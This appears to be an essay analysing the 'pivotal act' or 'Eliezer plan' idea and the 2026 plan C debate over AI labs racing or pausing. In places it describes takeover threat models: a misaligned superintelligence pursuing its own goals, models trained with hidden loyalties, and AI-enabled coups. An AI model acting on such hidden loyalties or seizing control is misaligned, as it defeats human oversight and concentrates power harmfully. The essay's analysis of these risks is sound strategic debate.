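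A failure of alignment would do the most damage. A lab that gave a misaligned AI control of most of the world's chips might cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent, and nobody else would have the compute to resist. Yudkowsky expects this to happen if the AI is built with anything like present methods, which is one reason he campaigns for a halt instead.

If the lab's lead is too small, trying to stop the others starts a fight that the lab can lose. Its rivals would have months to respond while the lab bought up chips, and one of them might try the same thing. A lab under that pressure would probably also spend less time on alignment, so a small lead makes a misaligned AI more likely.

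Judgement is the hardest condition to check from inside the lab. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the weapons. He expected a far worse war once both sides had them. The United States did not follow this advice. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. There were close calls, so Russell may have been right about the odds. But a government that acted on his forecast would have risked starting a war to prevent one that has not happened.

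Mistakes become more likely when several labs each face the same decision. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If any one of several groups can act for everybody, the group most convinced of the need to act will do so, and it may be convinced because of an error that the others avoided. If five labs each had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to stop the others, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did so, the same as the risk from the five careless developers.

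The lab's restraint would have to last for years. Buying or destroying today's GPUs does not stop manufacturers from making more, so the lab would need to control chip production for as long as it wanted to keep others out. Some critics of pivotal acts conclude that the lab would have to become a kind of world government. It could promise beforehand to give its power to elected governments, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

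### One company with everyone's chips

A lab strong enough to stop every rival would have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could also use for many other purposes. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses whether the holder of such an advantage would form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom thought a human organisation might hold back, because a takeover would be costly and uncertain and its own members might not cooperate. A superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals would have fewer reasons to hesitate.

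In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken these restraints on people too. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers, someone seizing power needs far fewer people to cooperate.

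Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey that leader instead of the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in a model during training, so that later users would not know whom it served. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. The "Eliezer plan" would deliberately give a small group this exclusive access.

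Proposed protections against a coup include training models to refuse to help with one, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Outsiders could check a lab's models much better if they had comparable AI, which the "Eliezer plan" would prevent. Employees would also lose influence once AI had taken over the research, because a frontier lab could then ignore a strike by its researchers, which it cannot do today.

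Someone who puts survival first can answer that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. This is a serious point, but it relies on a history in which tyrannies usually fell because enough people stopped obeying. A regime that didn't need people's obedience might last much longer.

Altman also objects to the "Eliezer plan" because of who would hold power. In a Cheeky Pint interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, released on 29 October 2026, ten days after the report of his staff talk, Altman said his industry had done a poor job of explaining why AI's benefits justify its dangers. He imagined the public hearing that people would lose their jobs and any control over their future, and would need "a crazy surveillance state" to keep AI from killing them. A company that meant to keep chips from everyone else for years would have to do much of that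 surveillance itself.

He had been more direct in an earlier speech. According to dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he said concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous, and warned against accepting "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". He also projected that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be in data centres by the end of 2028, though he admitted he could be wrong. If he is right, a company that controlled all the data centres would control most of that capacity.

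None of this answers the argument from extinction. If each independent superintelligence adds to the risk, a world with many is more dangerous than a world with one. Altman's position therefore also depends on the claim that society can withstand a dangerous AI if one appears. He made a version of this claim in the same speech under the name "AI resilience", meaning that society needs its own defences as well as alignment work inside the labs. People who agree with Yudkowsky that no such defence would work have much more reason to want a single winner, or no superintelligence at all.

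### The harm done by planning it

Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a lab can do damage by intending to stop the others, even if it never gets the chance. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. But he disagreed that the first group with safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy the other groups' hardware.

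Critch objected to stopping rivals "forcibly", by which he meant violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, generating mass media campaigns to get them shut down, and making threats. He did not list buying up GPUs at high prices, so some of his objections apply less to the purchase version of the "Eliezer plan".

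Critch expected such a project to breed distrust. It would have to recruit people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and other organisations would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would no longer know each other well, and a newcomer's ordinary doubts might look like disloyalty. One reader who thought Critch too hopeful about institutions still agreed with him about the downsides of advocating aggressive action. A lab might avoid some of the distrust by keeping its plan secret, but employees who left would still know about it.

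A rival that learned of the plan would have a reason to hurry, because it would expect to lose its hardware unless it won first. A company losing only customers can hope to recover. Critch thought people at rival labs might also fear for their own safety, because an attack on their machines could accidentally hurt them. One could reply that the labs would race anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. That suggests the plan would intensify a race already begun for money, but it would do so when caution mattered most.

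Critch also worried that a team that had spent years preparing to save the world with one decisive act would feel pressure to "finally make a difference", and to act before competitors could defend themselves. A defender of planning could say that a lab that had refused to think about the question would be worse off in a crisis, because it would have to improvise.

Critch did think humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for use if an AI escaped onto the internet or a country was building one recklessly. But he wanted someone other than the AI labs to have that job. This would remove the conflict of interest, though the labs might still be the only organisations with good enough AI to do it.

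His main complaint about the reasoning was that it offers a false choice between doom and one group acting alone. He argued that long before a lab has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the lab does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

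The most common reply was that the outsiders might not listen. One reader asked what good it does to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, people who favour a pivotal act are more pessimistic than Critch about institutions, but have not committed a fallacy, and may still think their own plan is unlikely to succeed. Another reader suggested that any strategy needs some mix of technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other.

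Events since 2022 partly support both sides. The American government's June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that alarming evidence can lead officials to act very fast, but the order lasted only weeks. Governments have responded to evidence more than the pessimists expected, but their measures have fallen far short of a halt.

One reader questioned the assumption, shared by Critch and his opponents, that a safe AI in the lead would not be enough. The reader suggested that the leading project could use its AI to develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that launched one, and help rival groups reach compromises. But the reader later realized that a less cautious project might overtake the leader while it spent time on safety work.

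In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. He conceded that this would take more coordination than a single act, but thought it might be more practical and would involve less extreme risks. According to one reader's paraphrase of the exchange below Critch's post, Yudkowsky said that even Critch's example of an "AI immune system" would include steps too extreme for most people to consider. If so, spreading the work among many institutions would not remove the need for such steps.

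Critch also wanted people to stop joking about such plans. He had often heard someone say that a lab "should just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories) and then deny having meant it. But at least a dozen people he had met did mean it, and an outsider could not tell who was serious. Altman's remark about melting everyone's GPUs could also leave competitors unsure whether he meant it.

### The dispute over plan C

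In November 2026 people who worry about AI risk argued over a milder strategy, in which safety-minded labs get ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this "plan C" in *Against SURA* (2026). He prefers "plan A", a worldwide pause that would ideally last for decades, with plan C as the fallback if the world fails to agree on one.

Under plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the other companies allowed. A six-month lead would allow a pause of up to six months. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release what they hoped was an aligned superintelligence just before a less careful company could release its own.

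Alexander wants the labs to wait until late in the race because they could then do alignment research with AI that is nearly superintelligent. If such an AI made the research ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be worth 20 months of work at today's pace. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous and would require the labs to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a pause.

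Alexander criticizes a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters believe that a company worried about alignment must stop even if nobody else does, and that its employees should quit. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues without those companies, in which case the least careful developers would reach superintelligence first.

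Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that someone who keeps building a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". He conceded what he considered Alexander's best point, that a worldwide pause may well fail and so the world as a whole should prepare for plan C too. But he did not think this meant any particular person or company had to work on plan C, since different groups can prepare for different outcomes.

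Mowshowitz also doubted that calls to stop do plan C much harm. He thought extreme calls might harm it if only the careful labs listened. He expected reasonable ones to help on balance even if the race went on, though he was unsure. He was also uncertain about plan C's prospects, and respected people who thought alignment almost hopeless under such conditions. He said building superintelligence might end in disaster even if somebody solved alignment.

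The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A lab could stop training new models on its own and start again if nobody followed. During the pause, it could move the researchers to alignment and to its existing products instead of dismissing them. It would lose some of its lead but not permanently concede the race to its competitors. The lab could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with other companies.

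Alexander would rather have the labs promise to pause if others do. Irving did not think this was necessarily easier to get. A company that has made such a promise has to use ambiguous evidence and guesses about its rivals' strategy to decide whether they have really paused. Companies seldom act on evidence like that.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, raised a more basic objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared plan C with an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He wrote that Alexander's version was wise and careful in tone, but that the two plans were almost the same in practice. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly so that they have it before the bad side does.

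Buterin argued against Alexander using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. If good people rely on violence, they win only by luck. Buterin thinks plan C has the same fault, because more chips and faster research put a lab ahead whatever its values are. Every frontier lab says it takes safety seriously, and if each followed plan C while counting only itself as careful, the result would be an ordinary race.

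*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander repeated that he wanted a pause that included governments or, failing that, one among the more careful companies. He accepted that the companies might not manage it, but denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. For example, he would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but would not want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He also thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army.

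Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens starts a militia to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it defeated the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an employee of an AI safety company learns that the company has begun building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than those at another company already building one.

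Unlike Alexander's comparisons, Pace's include the danger that the better side's own project could kill everyone by accident. Ukraine's army does not pose that danger, and a nuclear weapon normally stays in its silo unless someone launches it. But Pace's Mexican government can arrest both groups, while nobody has comparable authority over every AI developer in the world. Plan C is meant for a world where nobody gets that authority.

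In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was less sure than either of them what a lab should do in these circumstances. He argued that a company that takes it upon itself to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change those circumstances. By that standard, a lab following plan C would have to work at least as hard for plan A as on its next model.

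### How close plan C comes to the "Eliezer plan"

Plan C begins much as the "Eliezer plan" does. One lab, or a few, gets ahead of the rest and builds superintelligence without anyone else's agreement. But a lab following plan C lets its rivals keep their chips and catch up while it works on safety.

A lab that started with plan C might still drift towards the "Eliezer plan". To release its AI at the last possible moment, it would have to know how far behind its rivals were, and they would be hiding their progress. If it thought it had six months but might have only four, it would have to give up two months of safety research or risk coming second. It could avoid that choice by cutting off its rivals' supply of new chips.

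Plan C also leaves open what the aligned superintelligence would do after its release. The less careful labs would presumably finish their own a few weeks or months later, and someone might then have to use the first system to stop them.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) believes Anthropic is heading for that. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it will then pause, use its lead for alignment research, finish the intelligence explosion and "gamble on a pivotal act". Anthropic has not described its strategy this way, and Amodei's account of it is quite different.

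CA23 sees some merit in the strategy because few other plans for lasting safety are worked out in any detail, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. Even if AI made alignment research ten times as fast, that lead would allow the equivalent of less than ten months of ordinary work.
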